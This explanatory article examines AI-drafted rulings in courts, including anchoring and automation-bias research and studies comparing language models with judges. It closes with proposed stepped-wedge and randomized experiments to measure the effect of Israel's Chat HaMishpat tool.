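Nathan Hochman, the Los Angeles County district attorney, objects that an AI draft could influence judges before they have analysed the case themselves. An anonymous judge outside the Learned Hand pilot told the press that even a draft the judge rejects becomes a "reference point" for everything that follows. Psychologists call this anchoring, which means that people tend to stay close to the first number or opinion they see.

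Rob Oftring, the court's spokesman, defended the pilot by saying that research attorneys and law clerks have long summarised cases and helped to draft rulings without taking over the judge's role. Klapper also defended it, saying that judges can check the tool's sources themselves and that its Deep Verify feature compares every sentence of a draft with the sources it cites.

Oftring's point doesn't fully answer Hochman, who had made the same comparison himself. He said that a tentative view from a human clerk already "greatly influences" the judge. If he is right, the courts have accepted this influence for decades, and the question is whether AI makes it worse. It might, because clerks may lean in different directions, some towards claimants and others towards defendants, while a single tool could push every judge in the country the same way.

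Checking the sources would catch an invented quotation but, as with summaries, not a better argument that the draft left out.

### Experiments on anchoring and automation bias

Thomson Reuters' *invisible judgments* cites a study of 167 US federal magistrate judges which found that anchoring and similar biases affected their decisions. In one task, the judges set damages for an injured man. Some first had to rule on a baseless motion claiming that his case was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. They awarded him 29% less on average than judges who had not seen the motion. The anchor in that task was a single figure. A draft ruling also gives reasons, which could make it more persuasive but also easier to criticise.

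*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested almost exactly what Hochman fears, though with members of the public. In the study, 150 people in Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A supposed AI system gave its own assessment, which was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. Half of the participants saw this assessment before giving their own judgment, and half saw it afterwards. When they saw it, all participants also had to confirm or change it.

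| Share of participants who were correct | Saw the AI's view first | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment when the AI was wrong | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| Own judgment in both cases where the AI was right | 63.2% | 35.1% |
| Response to the AI's wrong assessment | 34.2% | 43.2% |

In the top row, seeing a wrong assessment first cut the share of correct judgments by 29 percentage points, which supports Hochman. The second row shows that people did much better when they had first seen a correct assessment, so whether an early draft helps or harms depends on how often it is right.

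The bottom row suggests that making judges form a view before they open the draft would do little to protect them from its mistakes. People who judged first did well until they saw the AI's wrong assessment. When they then had to confirm or change it, only 43.2% gave the right answer, and the difference from the other group was small enough to be due to chance. Only 25 of the 150 participants endorsed the wrong assessment. Many apparently lost confidence and chose "medium" instead.

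A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, used clearer evidence and asked people to rate guilt from 0 to 100. When the statements pointed to innocence but the AI suggested guilt, people who had judged first gave an average rating of 18.1, compared with 28.2 for those who had seen the AI's view first, a medium-sized effect of about half a standard deviation. Both averages were still well on the side of innocence, so in easy cases the wrong advice weakened people's judgments without reversing them.

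Professional judges would probably do better than the participants, who had no sources to check. Judges have legal training and must give reasons, which an appeal court may read. But the participants read a handful of statements at a time, while an overloaded judge may have strong reasons to accept a plausible draft.

Real judges have for years used one kind of machine advice, scores that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or fail to appear in court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on these scores, most of it American, and concluded that they have had at most modest effects on decisions about bail and sentences. Judges often overrode them. This is good evidence that judges don't follow whatever a computer recommends.

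But officials in Catalonia who use a similar system for prisoners disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, according to figures cited by Agudo and colleagues, even though just 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. One reason may be that the system makes the first assessment and the official then confirms or changes it. Draft rulings are closer to this than to the American scores, because a judge who rejects a draft has to write another one, while ignoring a score takes no extra work.

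*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 7,651 participants. People considered decisions by an algorithm less fair than decisions by a human judge, but the gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even if the review was minimal. Among Black liberal participants, the gap only shrank. Public opinion is therefore unlikely to do much to make courts review AI output carefully, because a court could keep the public's trust with a review that catches very few errors.

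### Language models and judges on the same case

Even an error-free draft could change the outcome of a case, because language models may weigh legal arguments differently from judges. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had already decided in an earlier experiment. The case had four versions, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or not and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it.

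Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions but sympathy did not, while the reverse was true for the judges. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment resembled the model. Posner and Saran tried and failed to make the model behave more like the judges by changing its instructions.

This may count in the model's favour, since courts are supposed to treat like cases alike whether or not the defendant is likeable. It may also be that experienced judges know when a rule gives an unjust result and that the students had yet to learn this. The experiment can't settle which interpretation is right. It had only 31 judges, about eight for each of the four versions, and GPT-4o is now an old model. No judge saw the model's answer, so the experiment also doesn't show how judges would rule with its help. But if judges do anchor on drafts, a tool with the same tendencies as GPT-4o would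 move rulings towards precedent and away from sympathy, and checking the citations wouldn't reveal the shift.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, a University of Haifa study, compared the sentences that GPT, Gemini and Claude set in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence, with those set by 123 retired judges. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges'. This matters to defendants, because their sentence should not depend on which judge they get. But consistency is only an advantage if the typical sentence is about right, since a model that is too harsh will be too harsh every time.

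### Why a before-and-after comparison would mislead

Simply comparing how many cases Israel's courts closed in the year before and the year after the rollout of Chat HaMishpat would give the wrong answer about the tool's effect, because dozens of new judges took office in the same year.

A hypothetical court has ten judges who each close 1,000 cases a year. Two new judges join in the year the tool is introduced, and they close only 600 cases each because they are still learning the job. Even if the tool has no effect, the court's total rises from 10,000 to 11,200, and the Courts Administration could announce that AI had increased output by 12%.

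Dividing by the number of judges is also misleading, because the average falls from 1,000 cases per judge to 933 and the tool appears to have slowed the court down by 7%. Other changes would distort the comparison too. For example, a wave of simple claims would make the courts look faster, and more AI-written filings might make them slower.

### A fairer test for Israel

A better method is to give the tool to some courts earlier than others and compare them over the same months. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge design, and Quebec used a version of it for individual judges. The Courts Administration could divide the courts into four groups and add one group every three months. Every court would have the tool within a year, and those still waiting would serve as the comparison group until then.

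The basic calculation is:

effect = (change in courts with the tool) − (change in courts still waiting)

If closed cases per judge rise from 1,000 to 1,070 in courts with the tool and from 1,000 to 1,040 in courts still waiting for it, the estimated effect is 30 cases per judge, or 3%. Anything that affects both groups equally, such as a new procedural rule, cancels out.

The effect of new judges cancels out only if both groups of courts get similar numbers of them. In 2026 new judges went mainly to certain kinds of courts, so the Courts Administration should draw lots separately within each kind, such as traffic courts or family courts. It should not start with the courts that volunteer or have the longest queues. The analysis should also account for the number and experience of each court's judges every month, much as Mehmood and colleagues accounted for sitting judges and vacancies.

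A trial could instead switch the tool on for half of each judge's cases, which would give a larger sample but could underestimate the tool's influence in normal use. Judges may respond differently to advice that they see all the time. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models this problem for algorithmic recommendations. In its model, a judge follows recommendations more readily when a larger share of cases come with one. Judges would also carry over what they learned from one case to the next.

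Israel has fewer courts than the 118 in the Pakistani trial, which makes small effects harder to detect. But if the Net HaMishpat system can supply the dates of filings and decisions, researchers could measure how long each judge takes from the last filing to the ruling, instead of relying on totals for a whole district.

Speed alone would be a poor measure of success. The Courts Administration should also have lawyers check every quotation and reference in a random sample of rulings, without telling them which courts had the tool. This would catch errors that the parties never appeal.

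If all 1,650 users already have access, the courts can no longer stagger the rollout of the tool. They could still stagger the training, which made a big difference in Pakistan, or the next major feature, such as a summary of the whole case file.

None of this would show whether drafts sway judges. That needs a separate experiment with invented case files, so that no real litigant bears the risk. Every judge would get the same evenly balanced file with a draft ruling. Half of the drafts would favour the claimant and half the defendant, and the measure would be:

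influence = share ruling for the claimant after a draft for the claimant − share ruling for the claimant after a draft for the defendant

If 65% of judges rule for the claimant after the first kind of draft and 45% after the second, the draft's influence is 20 percentage points. The researchers could then give judges the same draft, telling some that a legal assistant wrote it and others that Chat HaMishpat did. This would test whether judges are more cautious with a machine's draft than with a colleague's, which neither Hochman nor the Los Angeles court can currently know.

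An experiment with about 100 judges for each kind of draft would detect a 20-point influence four times out of five. Comparing the two supposed authors would require more judges, but Israel has about 800, and each could decide several short files in an afternoon.
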